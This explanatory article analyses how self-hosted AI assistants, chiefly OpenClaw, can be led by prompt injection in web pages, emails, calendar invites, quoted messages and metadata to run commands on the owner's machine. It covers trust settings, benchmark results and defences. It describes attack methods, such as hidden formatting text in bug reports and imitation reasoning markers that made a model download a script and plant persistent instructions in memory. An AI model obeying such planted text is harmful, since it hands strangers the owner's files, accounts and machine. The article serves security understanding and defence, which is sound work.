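# Remote code execution through personal AI assistants: how messages, web pages and memory can lead to commands on the owner's machine

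## What a self-hosted assistant is and how it runs commands

A self-hosted personal AI assistant is a program that connects a large language model to one person's messaging apps, accounts and files. It runs on hardware that person controls, such as a laptop, a home server or a rented machine. The owner is the person who installed the assistant and on whose authority it acts. When the owner sends it a message from a phone, the assistant can respond by searching the web, sending an email, editing a file, or running a command in the shell, the text interface to a computer's operating system.

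Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *ASTELD*, place such programs among autonomous agents, which they define as software that keeps state between interactions, plans in several steps, calls outside tools, and acts without human approval of each step. A chatbot has neither the tools nor the lasting state, so misleading it results in a bad answer, whereas misleading an assistant of this kind can result in a bad command on the owner's machine.

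OpenClaw is the best-documented example. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger published its first version in November 2025 under the name Warelay. By January 2026 it was called Clawdbot, the name with which Li and colleagues begin its history. After trademark complaints from Anthropic, the maker of the model Claude, Steinberger renamed it Moltbot on 27 January and OpenClaw about three days later. It then gained 60,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-hosting site GitHub in four days, became the most-starred software project there on 3 March, and had more than 360,000 stars by late April, according to Li and colleagues. Stars measure attention rather than installations. Steinberger joined OpenAI in February and announced a foundation to look after the project. Version 2.0, formally v2026.8.1, came out on 30 August 2026. *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally* (Rudolph, 2026) credits it to 933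 contributors and counts 106 earlier releases in 230 days. OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* describes the October release. Default settings may change within a month at this pace, so a statement about how OpenClaw behaves needs a version or a date.

Other systems share the design. Nous Research's *Agent Loop Internals* describes the same cycle of prompt assembly, model call and tool execution in Hermes Agent, and its *Which File Does What?* describes how Hermes also saves facts to memory by itself and loads them in the next session. NanoClaw, a smaller alternative, runs its agents in containers. Li and colleagues classify more than 50 derivatives of OpenClaw. Large companies now run similar assistants as services. ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026) names Meta's Muse, Grok Bot and OpenAI's dots, and reports that a single dot can now work on several of its user's own computers.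 Attacks that steer the model are relevant to this whole class of software, while a bug in OpenClaw's code affects only OpenClaw and perhaps the derivatives that copied the code.

### The parts

A channel connects the assistant to one messaging service, such as WhatsApp, Telegram or Signal. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) counts fifteen channels in OpenClaw, each with its own code for checking who sent a message. The gateway is the central program that links the messaging apps, the model and the tools. OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, which predates version 2.0, describes one long-running gateway per machine, which by default listens at an address that only that machine can reach. Phones and other computers can connect to the gateway and offer functions of their own, such as the camera, screen recording or location.

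"Self-hosted" describes the gateway and its files. The language model can run locally, but it often runs elsewhere, for example on a commercial service that receives the text over the internet. The model retains nothing of the conversation between calls. As freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* explains, it has no access to history or capabilities unless the software puts them into the request. All the text the model receives for one step is its context window.

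For persistent memory, the assistant writes notes to ordinary files, which the software loads again in later conversations. OpenClaw's *System prompt*, also from before version 2.0, lists files for the assistant's character, facts about the owner and long-term memory, most of which enter the context window at every turn, up to a default total of 60,000 characters. A skill is an installable package of instructions, often with scripts, for a particular task. The context window normally holds only a short list of the available skills, and the model opens the full instructions when a task requires them.

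The last component is the command tool, which OpenClaw calls exec. OpenClaw's *Exec tool*, as it stood in November 2026, warns that disabling the separate tools for writing and editing files does not make exec read-only, because a shell command can also create, change or delete files.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose the owner asks on Telegram, "Which files in my Downloads folder take up the most space?" The Telegram channel receives the message and checks the sender's account against an allowlist, the list of people whose messages it will pass on. How strict this check is depends on the owner's settings. The channel then identifies which conversation the message belongs to and places it in the gateway's queue.

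The software then joins the project's base instructions, the list of skills, the memory files, the earlier conversation and the new message into one long text, called the context, and sends it to the model.

The model can return an ordinary reply or a tool call, which is structured output that specifies an action for the surrounding software to take. Here it would name the command tool and include, as a parameter, a command that lists the folder's contents by size. The tool call is only text and does nothing on the machine until the software intercepts it, checks it against the owner's policy for commands, and runs the command. Under the default setting of November 2026, the command runs inside a sandbox (a restricted environment that limits what it can reach) if one is active, and otherwise on the machine that hosts the gateway. According to Suwansathit and colleagues, an unsandboxed command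 there has full access to files and processes.

The software adds the output, a list of names and sizes, to the context window and calls the model again with the longer text. This time the model returns a sentence for the owner. The gateway sends it to Telegram, and the software saves the exchange. A harder request would take many more rounds before any reply appeared. OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, from before version 2.0, gives 48 hours as the default limit for one run.

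| Step | Whose text enters | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| Message arrives | The sender's | The messaging service, which delivers it |
| Sender check | None; the check uses the sender's account identity | The channel's code, under the owner's settings |
| Context assembly | The OpenClaw developers', the skill authors', the owner's, and the assistant's own earlier notes | The gateway's code |
| Tool call | None from outside | The model |
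| Execution | None from outside | The command policy, under the owner's settings |
| Result returns | That of whoever named the files | The gateway's code, which passes the result on |

Code applies fixed rules in every row except the choice of command, which the model makes based on everything in the middle column. In the last row, strangers' words enter the context window even though the owner started the task and no stranger sent a message, because websites choose the names of the files people download from them. OpenClaw cleans tool results before recording them, but its documentation describes that cleaning in terms of size and image data, and it offers no filter for what the text means.

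### Two routes to remote code execution

In ordinary software, remote code execution (RCE) means that an outsider runs code of their choosing on a machine they do not control. A web server should treat a visitor's input, such as a name, a search term or a photograph, as data. If a programming error lets a specially built photograph overwrite part of the server's memory, the server may start to execute bytes that the visitor supplied. Suwansathit and colleagues observe that the code determines the behaviour of a traditional application. An outsider who cannot change the code has to look for bugs in how it handles input. With RCE, the attacker gains whatever powers the program had.

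A personal assistant can fail in the same way. If the gateway accepted a connection without requiring its access token, anyone who could reach it over the network might run commands directly, without involving the model. This first route, the software flaw, has a familiar remedy. Someone finds the faulty check, the developers correct it, and owners install the update.

On the second route, every component works as designed. The sender check admits a permitted sender, the gateway assembles the context correctly, the model emits a well-formed tool call, and the command policy allows a kind of command that the owner has permitted. But some of the text in the context window came from an attacker, and it has led the model to request a command that serves the attacker. Suwansathit and colleagues point out that the software cannot tell this call from one the owner wanted, because the two look alike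 when they arrive. They name the stage before the call "context manipulation" and find no counterpart to it in MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of intruders' tactics. In their view, any system that puts a language model between input and execution has this stage, not only OpenClaw. Developers and researchers disagree over whether such a case counts as a vulnerability, even though a stranger's command has run on the owner's machine.

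Counts of security advisories understate the risk from the context window. Between 31 January and 15 April 2026, OpenClaw received 470 advisories, which are formal notices of a weakness. Suwansathit and colleagues assign 121 of them to the gateway's connections, 119 to the channels and only 11 to the context window. An advisory usually records a defect that a developer can repair, but when a model acts on the wrong sentence, there is no faulty line of code to fix. Suwansathit and colleagues consider the 11 more important than their number suggests, because manipulation of the context takes place above every check that the software performs.

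The routes can also combine. Three advisories in the same corpus, each rated moderate or high on its own, describe flaws that together lead from a model's tool call to unauthenticated code execution in the host process. Injected text could cause the model to make that tool call. Installing every update closes this particular path, but the owner still has to consider the second route.

### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

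Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker sends the text to the assistant, and indirect when the attacker plants it in something the assistant will read, such as a web page, an email or a document. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant summarizing a web page where hidden text tells it to disclose its context or take up another task. If the model complies, the writer of the page gains powers that the owner never granted. Li and colleagues class this as an authorization bypass when the assistant holds private data, reads outside content and can act on outside services.

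Databases once had a similar problem. Attackers typed pieces of database commands into web forms, and carelessly written programs inserted them into their own commands. The fix was to send the command and the form text to the database separately, so that nothing a visitor typed could become part of the command.

A language model receives the owner's request, the memory files and a stranger's web page as a single sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words), with no separate channel for instructions. It continues that sequence according to patterns from its training. Developers insert labels to separate the owner's messages from tool results, and they train models to use those labels. But the labels are part of the same sequence, and nothing enforces the model's learned tendency to follow them. Wang and colleagues report work by Deng and colleagues in which imitation labels in outside content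 blurred the line between the user's instructions and tool output.

A model that ignored every instruction that did not come from the owner would be unable to do some ordinary work. Owners ask assistants to follow the installation steps on a web page or answer the questions in an email, and a skill consists entirely of somebody else's instructions. To decide whether to act on an instruction in outside text, the model has to infer what the owner meant from the same stream of text that the attacker has written into.

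OpenClaw includes a short safety reminder in its base instructions, but its documentation describes such guardrails as advisory, meaning that they guide the model but don't enforce anything. Models refuse many injected instructions, but there is no guarantee that they will refuse all of them. For enforcement, the documentation refers owners to controls outside the model, such as tool policies, command approvals and sandboxes.

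### Who attacks, and for what

*Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts attackers by where their text enters the system. Four groups matter here, and each must overcome a different obstacle.

- Strangers write to the assistant directly or post in a group that it reads. They need a channel that lets the message through.
- Known contacts have the owner's permission to chat, though the owner would not hand them the keyboard. Other users of a shared installation belong here, and so does a thief who has taken over a friend's account.
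- Website authors, and people who write emails or documents, need never contact the assistant. They have to place their text where it is likely to read it.
- Skill authors need the owner, or the assistant, to install their package.

Jin and colleagues also include an attacker who impersonates one of the owner's devices and connects to the gateway. This attack targets the software's own checks and does not require persuading the model.

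Jin and colleagues divide attackers' goals into redirecting the assistant's task, extracting data and causing destructive actions. Credentials are an obvious target because passwords, login sessions and the keys to paid services give access to further accounts. With access to messages, an attacker can read the owner's history and write to other people in the owner's name. Attackers may take money from a payment account the assistant can reach, or benefit indirectly by using a stolen key to run up charges with a model provider. Some also want lasting access, and Suwansathit and colleagues list persistent backdoors among the possible outcomes, along with spread to other users through the channel that distributes skills.

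Several of these aims require no shell command. For example, an assistant with access to a mailbox can leak the mailbox's contents by sending one email. But a command run outside a sandbox can also read any file its user account can read, including files no one meant to connect to the assistant, and it can install a program that keeps running after the conversation ends.

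## How web pages, emails and documents can trigger commands

Even if the owner configures the assistant to accept messages from nobody else, strangers can still get text to the model, because the assistant reads web pages, emails and documents they wrote. The sender check does not stop this because it examines the account that sent the request, and in an indirect prompt injection that account belongs to the owner.

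### From a planted sentence to a command

An instruction planted in a web page can trigger a command only if the assistant reads it, for example when the owner asks for a summary of the page. An attacker can publish a page and wait for a search to lead the assistant there, or add a comment to a page that many people visit. Email is easier, since the attacker needs only the owner's address. If the assistant processes mail as it arrives, it will read the instruction without the owner asking for anything. The owner can keep the assistant from reading planted instructions by limiting it to sources that strangers cannot write to, but that excludes most of the web and any ordinary inbox.

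The text must then reach the context window. A fetching tool may cut off a long page before the planted passage, or a filter may remove it. But the tool may also pass on text that a browser would never display, so the owner and the model can read different versions of the same page. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 test that exploited this difference in a commercial assistant that diagnoses software bugs from GitHub reports. The researchers put instructions in parts of a report's formatting that appear only as blank space on the page. A developer who checked the report saw nothing wrong, but the assistant received the raw text and ran the researchers' commands on the machine that hosted it. Its development team had assumed that a developer who handed over a report consented to everything the assistant did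 next.

The model then has to act on the text. It may ignore the instruction, mention it to the owner, or comply, and it can request a shell command only if the software has given it the command tool in that conversation. Planted text can work even if it isn't phrased as an order. In the same test, attackers could write a bug report with an invented error trace that did not match the program's code. The assistant often treated the bug report as correct despite the mismatch, and it could be led to edit its own copy of the program to fit the invented error.

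The software must also accept the tool call. The command policy cannot recognize the attacker's intent, but forbidding the command or requiring the owner's approval still works, because neither depends on whether the attacker has misled the model. Finally, the command must do what the attacker intended. Attackers often use a short command to download and start a longer program, and the download fails in a sandbox without internet access.

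The attacker needs every link to hold, so the chances multiply:

P(command runs) = P(assistant reads the text) × P(model requests the command, once it has read the text) × P(software runs the command, once the model has requested it)

Most published success rates measure only how often the model follows malicious instructions it has read. If the owner has switched off approvals and uses no sandbox, a command the model issues is almost certain to run on the owner's machine, so the model's judgement is the only safeguard left. The owner may notice nothing, because the assistant can run the command and still return an accurate summary of the article it was asked to read.

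### The HiddenLayer demonstration

In *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw* (February 2026), McCauley, Schulz and colleagues at the security company HiddenLayer placed an instruction in a web page and had a user ask OpenClaw to summarize the page. The model called the command tool, which downloaded a script from the researchers' server and ran it. The researchers do not name the model or report how many attempts they made, so the demonstration shows that the attack was possible but not how often it succeeds.

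The planted text imitated the markers that OpenClaw's base instructions tell the model to put around its own reasoning, so the attacker's words resembled a conclusion the model had already reached. According to McCauley and colleagues, this made the attack more reliable and let them use a much simpler text.

OpenClaw ran the command without asking the user to approve it and without a sandbox. A sandbox was available, but the user had to switch it on, and by default the command tool had access to the whole system. The base instructions advised the model to stay within its own working folder unless the user asked otherwise, but the software did not enforce this.

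The script then added instructions to a file that OpenClaw loads into later conversations, so the attacker kept access after the chat ended. MITRE (2026) included the case in a review of OpenClaw incidents that month. To counter prompt injection, it recommends filters around the model and restrictions on tool use when the model handles untrusted data. Such a restriction would have stopped this command even though the page had deceived the model.

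### Less obvious ways in

Most owners would recognize a web page or an email as somebody else's text. Eykholt and colleagues, who also reviewed OpenClaw's code as it stood in February 2026, add search results, local files and photographs from a connected phone to these sources. A model that interprets images can read text in a photograph, including text that someone put there for the model to read.

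Attachments deserve more suspicion than the emails that carry them, because a spreadsheet or PDF can hold thousands of words that the owner never looks at. Owners give such files to an assistant to avoid reading them.

The sender of a calendar invitation writes its title, location and description, and some calendar services add the event before the recipient accepts it. When the owner asks "What do I have tomorrow?", the assistant fetches the sender's text along with the meeting time. A link preview, the short title and description that a messaging app shows beneath a link, comes from the linked website. If a channel passes the preview to the model with the message, the model receives the website author's text inside a message from the owner.

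In several cases OpenClaw itself gave such data a position of trust. Among the 470 advisories of early 2026, Suwansathit and colleagues identify four in which incidental data reached the model in a form that could pass for instruction:

- OpenClaw put descriptive data about a Slack channel at the start of the base instructions, the part of the context that models are trained to obey most.
- It copied headers from the logs of Sentry, a service that collects error reports from software, into the context word for word. Error logs often record data that an outside visitor sent.
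- It displayed the names of linked resources as if they were the assistant's own memory.
- It inserted parts of file paths into the description of the assistant's workspace, so whoever named a folder could write there.

Suwansathit and colleagues trace all four to the same assumption by the developers, who treated these fields as information and did not consider that someone might write instructions in them. The assumption is reasonable in most software, since a channel description does no harm in a program that only displays it. In an assistant, however, the description becomes part of the text that determines the next action.

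A developer can correct these four flaws by moving or labelling the data, but the model still reads the data and may follow instructions in it. Owners are also unlikely to notice this kind of attack, because asking an assistant about an error log doesn't seem like opening a stranger's message.

### How often injection succeeds in OpenClaw

In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) measured injection in a working installation of OpenClaw 2026.3.24. They ran it on a rented server with a browser, test accounts for email and chat, and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. The planted texts were meant to make the assistant do five things: download a script and run it under the pretext of a security scan, send out wallet data found in local files, switch off the firewall and automatic updates, forward a summary of the inbox, and transfer money.

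An attack counted as successful only if the planted text influenced the run and the attacker's goal was achieved. A language model judged each transcript, and the researchers checked for traces such as sent emails, changed settings and transaction records.

Fifteen of the 169 cases used group chats, where other people can message the assistant. The other 154 also apply to an assistant that only its owner can message. The last column of the table combines those 154 cases.

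| Model | Email (50 cases) | Local document (50 cases) | Web page (50 cases) | Code repository (4 cases) | All 154 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2% | 0% | 0% | 2 of 4 | 1.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6% | 12% | 0% | 4 of 4 | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 20% | 34% | 0% | 4 of 4 | 20.1% |
| GLM-5 | 6% | 50% | 0% | 4 of 4 | 20.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% | 30% | 20% | 4 of 4 | 22.7% |

The attacker in this test did not adapt. Zhao and colleagues wrote ten templates, combined each with the five goals, and ran each of the fifty combinations once per model. A model that scored zero in the table may still be vulnerable. If an attack works 5% of the time, fifty independent attempts will all fail about one time in thirteen. The percentages also combine all five goals, so they are not rates of code execution alone.

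The web page, a tutorial on GitHub's text-sharing service, was the least effective entry point for four of the five models. The local document, a list of tasks left over from earlier work, was the most effective of the three larger groups for four of the five. One possible reason is that an assistant might reasonably act on such a list. Labelling may have mattered too. McCauley and colleagues report that in February OpenClaw labelled text from its page-fetching tool as untrusted, and they do not list local files among the labelled sources. LivePI did not test these explanations separately.

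In the repository cases, by contrast, the harmful behaviour was in the code itself, and the assistant ran it as part of an ordinary setup task. The attacker did not have to persuade the model to run an unusual command, because the owner had asked it to install the package. The repository column contains only four cases, which are enough to show that the attack can work but too few to give a good estimate of how often it would.

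### Results for newer models

Developers publish injection results in system cards, their reports on a model's tests and safeguards. Several use attacks collected by Gray Swan, a security company that runs public competitions in which people try to break models. The table gives results from Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's September card for GPT-6 Astra. The Opus 5 figures are for the model with extended reasoning and without additional detectors, and the Astra figure is for a version with safeguards enabled.

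| Model | Test | Attempts | Did the attacker adapt? | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, first quarter of 2026 | 1 | No | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, first quarter of 2026 | 15 | No | 2.0% |
| Muse Spark | Gray Swan, first quarter of 2026 | 15 | No | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, first quarter of 2026 | 1 | No | 3.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, first quarter of 2026 | 15 | No | 20.0% |
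| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, first quarter and April 2026 | 15 | No | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, first quarter and April 2026 | 15 | No | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Coding, 40 scenarios | 200 per scenario | Yes, using earlier models | 0.56% of attempts, 13 scenarios |
| Claude Opus 5 | Operating a computer's screen, 14 scenarios | 200 per scenario | Yes | 0.54% of attempts, 1 scenario |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | 10 per scenario | Yes | 3.70% of attempts, 11 scenarios |

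A figure for 15 attempts is the chance that at least one of them succeeds. GPT-5.6 Sol has two scores because the two Gray Swan sets differ. For the same reason, Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% don't show that Astra is four times as easy to attack.

Prompt injections are more likely to succeed when attackers can make repeated attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan results for that model, released in November 2025. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred would succeed about 99% of the time. The observed figure is lower because successes are concentrated in certain scenarios. Successful attacks on Opus 5 in the coding test were also concentrated. Its 0.56% rate amounts to about 45 successes in 8,000 attempts,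 and they fell in 13 of the 40 scenarios.

Someone who plants one page gets one attempt each time an assistant reads it, whereas a person who can message the assistant may try repeatedly. But an attacker can also test a page's text before publishing it. Anthropic calls its adaptive tests deliberately permissive, arguing that real attackers don't know the target deployment and risk detection if they keep trying. This argument is weaker for OpenClaw, whose code is public. An attacker can install it, connect a popular model, test texts until one works, and then publish that one. Eykholt and colleagues noticed a similar opportunity with the bug-fixing assistant, which replied in detail even to failed injections, so attackers could refine a text on their own projects before using it on someone else's.

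The success rate of attacks depends as much on the setting as on the model. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest rates in LivePI, and VentureBeat, citing the model's February 2026 system card, reports that all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment failed. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards reduced the 78.6% rate to 57.1%.

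OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which a browsing agent could find a simulated message board whose posts urged it to disclose private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed those instructions in 52% of runs, and Astra in none. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behaviour, so 52% is not an estimate of everyday risk, but it does show how much a model's failure rate can rise when the planted text suits the situation.

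These results don't show how often attacks would succeed against a current model in a current OpenClaw installation. LivePI tested OpenClaw, but with models that now have successors. Anthropic ran its browser test in Claude Cowork, its own assistant product, and chose scenarios in which the model always encountered the attack. That isolates the model's response, but a real assistant may never open the attacker's page, and it may have fewer protections if it does.

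### Training the model to resist

Developers train models to ignore instructions in outside text. OpenAI uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red to write injections, then trains the model to resist them while still completing the user's task. On OpenAI's own indirect attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23% and Astra resisted 99.79%. Training also drew on GPT-Red, so the improvement may be partly specific to attacks of this kind. The Gray Swan result supports a real but smaller gain. If Astra's 0.21% failure rate applied independently to each of 15 attempts, an attacker would succeed about 3% of the time, while Gray Swan estimated 8.5% on its own attacks.

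Direct attacks succeed far less often than indirect ones. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), Sol failed on about 0.05% of the attacks that arrived through chat and on 3.77% of those hidden in outside content, a rate roughly 75 times as high. One plausible reason is that a model can learn to rank the people who speak to it, but it has to let outside content influence how it does the task. For example, an assistant planning a trip must use the closing times on a museum's website but ignore a sentence on the same site that tells it to install something.

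### Marking outside text

Software can also put labels around outside text and tell the model to treat everything between them as data. Microsoft calls its version spotlighting and combines it with a separate detector, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. The method adds little overhead, and a model trained to follow the labels is more likely to recognize a stranger's instruction.

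OpenClaw had such labels in February 2026, but McCauley and colleagues found two weaknesses in them. The labels covered only some sources, including incoming webhooks (automatic notices from other services), Gmail and the page-fetching tool. The software also removed only exact copies of its labels from outside text, letting through close imitations of them and of other markers, such as those for the model's reasoning. In a second demonstration, the researchers used this second weakness to make the model abandon the user's request and run code.

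Developers can extend the labels to every source and remove imitations more thoroughly. But even a label that no outsider can forge would only help the model identify where a passage came from, and the model would still have to decide what to do with it.

### Detecting an attack before the model acts

A detector examines text for signs of injection before the model acts on it. The simplest kind looks for known phrases, a method McCauley and colleagues consider easy to evade. They recommend a classifier, a model trained to recognize attacks. Some systems use a general language model to judge the text, but the attacker's words can manipulate that model too.

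A detector can only catch attacks in text that passes through it. In the version that McCauley and colleagues examined, OpenClaw sent text to the model through several code paths, and there was no single point where an owner could filter all of it.

Anthropic uses detectors that inspect tool results. In its coding test, the detectors reduced the share of attempts that succeeded against Opus 5 from 0.56% to 0.18%, and the number of scenarios with at least one success from 13 to 4. For the older Opus 4.8, the number of such scenarios fell from 23 to 15. Opus 5 failed in one of 14 screen-operation scenarios both with and without the detectors.

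The best result came from what Anthropic calls auto mode, in which detectors check incoming text and a separate classifier blocks dangerous tool calls. No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in the 129 browser scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* draws an optimistic conclusion from this. The result is strong, but at the 95% confidence level it is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2% in scenarios of the same kind. It is also specific to Claude Cowork with auto mode on. An owner who connects Opus 5 to OpenClaw gets the model's training but may not get Anthropic's product safeguards.

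Zhao and colleagues built two similar defences for OpenClaw, a phrase-based filter on incoming text and a set of rules on tool calls. With GPT-5.3-Codex, successful attacks fell from 27.2% of all 169 cases to zero. The rules caused little disruption, interrupting 9 of 899 tool calls in 123 ordinary tasks. But the researchers had written seven of the rules for the resources that their own attacks targeted, and they tested the defences on only one model. They also counted an attack as stopped when the software referred the call to a person. They report combined results for the two defences, so readers can't tell how much the text filter contributed.

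Defences that do well against a fixed collection of attacks often do much worse once attackers adapt to them.

### Choosing a model

The evidence mostly supports the common advice to connect the strongest recent model. In Anthropic's browser test without added safeguards, the rate of successful attempts fell from 31.5% for Opus 4.8 to 3.70% for Opus 5. On OpenAI's version of the Gray Swan test, it fell from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for Astra. In LivePI, it ranged from 1.9% to 22.7% depending on the model, counting only the cases that an owner-only assistant could face. An owner who picks a cheaper or older model may give up a good deal of protection.

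However, a model's general ability is an unreliable guide to how well it resists these attacks. Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, was also the most robust against Gray Swan's attacks, with a success rate for attackers of 20.0% within 15 attempts, compared with 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. On OpenAI's own indirect attacks, the order was reversed, with Luna failing 2.94% of the time, Terra 3.32% and Sol 3.77%. Similarly, Anthropic's Mythos 5 did better than Sonnet 5 on the Gray Swan set but worse in the browser test, where 29.7% of attempts against it succeeded, compared with 0.93% against Sonnet 5.

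Settings can also affect how resistant a model is, but not in a consistent direction. With extended reasoning, the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 fell from 17.44% to 7.03% in the coding test but rose from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser test. The most useful results for an owner are therefore those from the kind of work the assistant will do, with the settings it will use.

Some risk remains even with a well-chosen model. The Decoder notes that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. If the benchmark's average success rate of 0.2% per attempt held for a page that a thousand assistants read, the attacker would steer about two of them. The number could be far higher if the attacker had already tested the text on the same model. An owner who cannot accept that risk can keep the command tool out of any conversation that reads outside text, but the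 assistant then cannot do tasks that need both.

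## How risk changes when other people can message the assistant

A person who can message the assistant chooses when it reads their text, sees the reply and can try again, whereas someone who plants a web page has to wait for an assistant to read it. The person sending messages may not need to deceive the model, because the assistant's ordinary job is to do what people ask in messages. OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, as it stood in September 2026, describes most failures as cases where someone sent a request and the assistant carried it out.

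### One trust boundary per gateway

A trust boundary separates parties who must not be able to use each other's authority. OpenClaw has one around the whole gateway but none between the people who use it. Its developers support a gateway that serves one operator (their word for the owner) or a team whose members trust each other, but not one shared by people who might attack one another. Those people need separate gateways, ideally on separate machines, or at least under separate operating system accounts.

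OpenClaw's description of who can share an assistant has widened slightly. Its documentation of 26 February 2026 described a personal assistant with one trusted operator. The May 2026 guidance kept that description but allowed a company team to share an assistant used only for business. By September, the general statement also covered teams whose members trust each other.

Everyone who can message an assistant with tools shares the authority to use those tools, because the gateway runs commands under its own account on the machine, whoever asked. If the owner's sister asks for a list of files, the model issues the same tool call as it would for the owner, and the request reaches the operating system from the same account.

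In May 2026, OpenClaw prevented people other than the owner from using chat to reach the tools that change the gateway's settings and schedule jobs. This restriction did not cover the command tool, which weakens the protection because a command running outside a sandbox can usually edit the settings file directly.

Separate sessions do not restrict what each sender can get the assistant to do. OpenClaw can give each sender their own session, which is a continuing conversation with its own history. This keeps the owner's messages out of the context window when a relative writes, but the relative's session still has access to the same tools, files and logged-in accounts. OpenClaw's developers explain that a session identifier only determines which conversation receives a message and does not grant or withhold any permission.

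Separate sessions stop one person's messages from appearing in another's conversation by accident, but they do little to stop a sender who asks the assistant to look for them. OpenClaw saves transcripts as ordinary files, so a sender who can get a command run outside a sandbox can have the assistant open them. The assistant also has session tools that list, read and search other conversations. In May these tools reached only the current session and any sessions it had started. By September, if the assistant ran outside a sandbox, they reached every session on the gateway by default.

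The developers apply the same model when they judge vulnerability reports. They normally close a report that assumes hostile users on one gateway, or that shows only a successful prompt injection, unless the reporter also got past an authentication check, a tool policy or a sandbox. They are therefore unlikely to release a fix for problems caused by sharing an assistant more widely than the model allows.

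### Who can get a message through

OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists*, also from September 2026, describes four policies for direct messages, which the owner can set for each channel:

- Pairing is the default. An unknown sender receives a code, and the gateway ignores their messages until the owner approves it. The code expires after an hour, and a channel holds at most three pending requests.
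- The allowlist policy blocks unknown senders without offering them a code.
- The open policy admits anyone. The owner must also add a wildcard to the channel's allowlist, so it is hard to choose by accident.
- The disabled policy ignores all direct messages.

With pairing, a stranger's messages don't reach the model unless the owner approves the sender, so the weak point is the owner's approval. A code shows that someone controls the account that received it, but not who that person is. An owner expecting a request from a friend might approve a stranger who uses the friend's name. The owner can avoid this by asking the friend to read out the code over the phone.

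In groups, the owner can also list which groups the assistant accepts and which members may trigger it, and can require those members to mention it by name. The gateway checks the group and the sender before it looks for a mention. Replying to one of the assistant's messages counts as a mention, but does not get an unlisted person past the sender check.

Requiring people to mention the assistant by name stops it from acting on every message in a busy group. This does not replace a list of permitted senders, because anyone can type the name.

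The advice on groups has become more relaxed. OpenClaw's documentation for version 2026.1.13 described open direct messages and open groups as last-resort settings, and the May guidance repeated this. By September the developers considered an open policy normal for a private room whose members the owner trusts. They still recommended sender lists or mention requirements for rooms where strangers can join or post. The newer advice depends on the owner knowing who is in the room, but in many groups other people can add members.

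According to OpenClaw's *Security*, as it stood in November 2026, most chat channels default to answering unknown senders with a pairing code and requiring groups to be on an allowlist. A few workplace channels, including ClickClack, instead trust everyone in the workspace by default.

A separate setting, session scope, determines whether direct messages from different people enter one conversation or several. In September the default was a single main session for all direct messages on all channels. This suits an owner who switches between a phone and a laptop, but if a relative also messages the assistant, the relative's words remain in the context window when the owner makes the next request. The owner can instead choose a separate session for each sender on each channel, or one session per sender across several channels.

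In May, the setup program chose separate sessions unless the owner had already set something else. By September it left the setting alone, so the shared session applied. Two owners who accepted every suggestion a few months apart may therefore have different session settings. OpenClaw's audit command recommends separate sessions if it detects direct messages from several people.

### Who can trigger the assistant and whose text it reads

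The rules above control whose message can start a run, but that message can bring in text from other people. This text can come from the message being replied to, earlier posts in a thread, forwarded messages or quotations.

Suppose a stranger posts instructions in a group where only the owner can trigger the assistant, so the gateway does not start a run. Later, the owner replies to the post and asks the assistant, "Is this right?" The gateway now starts a run with the owner's question and attaches the stranger's post. This puts the stranger's text in the context window of a run that has the owner's authority.

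OpenClaw has a setting that controls this accompanying text. By default, it passes everything on as received. The strictest option keeps only text from permitted senders, and a third option also keeps one message that the sender explicitly quoted. In the example above, the third option would still let the stranger's post through because the owner quoted it. The strictest option would remove the post, but then the assistant could not answer the question unless the owner pasted in the text.

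If a report shows only that a stranger's quoted message reached the model, OpenClaw's developers treat it as a suggestion for hardening, in line with their trust model. The owner can address the issue with this setting. A quoted message can still expose the owner to indirect prompt injection, just as a web page can.

### One assistant in four settings

Each row describes an assistant on the owner's home computer that can browse the web and run commands. The owner has not switched on a sandbox. The assistant does not ask for approval before running a command, which was OpenClaw's default in September 2026. The rows differ only in who can message the assistant.

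| Setting | Who can trigger tools | Whose text the model reads | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner only | The owner | The owner's, and that of anyone who wrote a page, email, file or quoted message it opens | Indirect injection; misuse of the owner's stolen messaging account |
| Two approved relatives | The owner and both relatives | All three people's, and that of the authors of anything they ask it to read | The same, with two more accounts to steal; a relative can have the owner's files read or changed |
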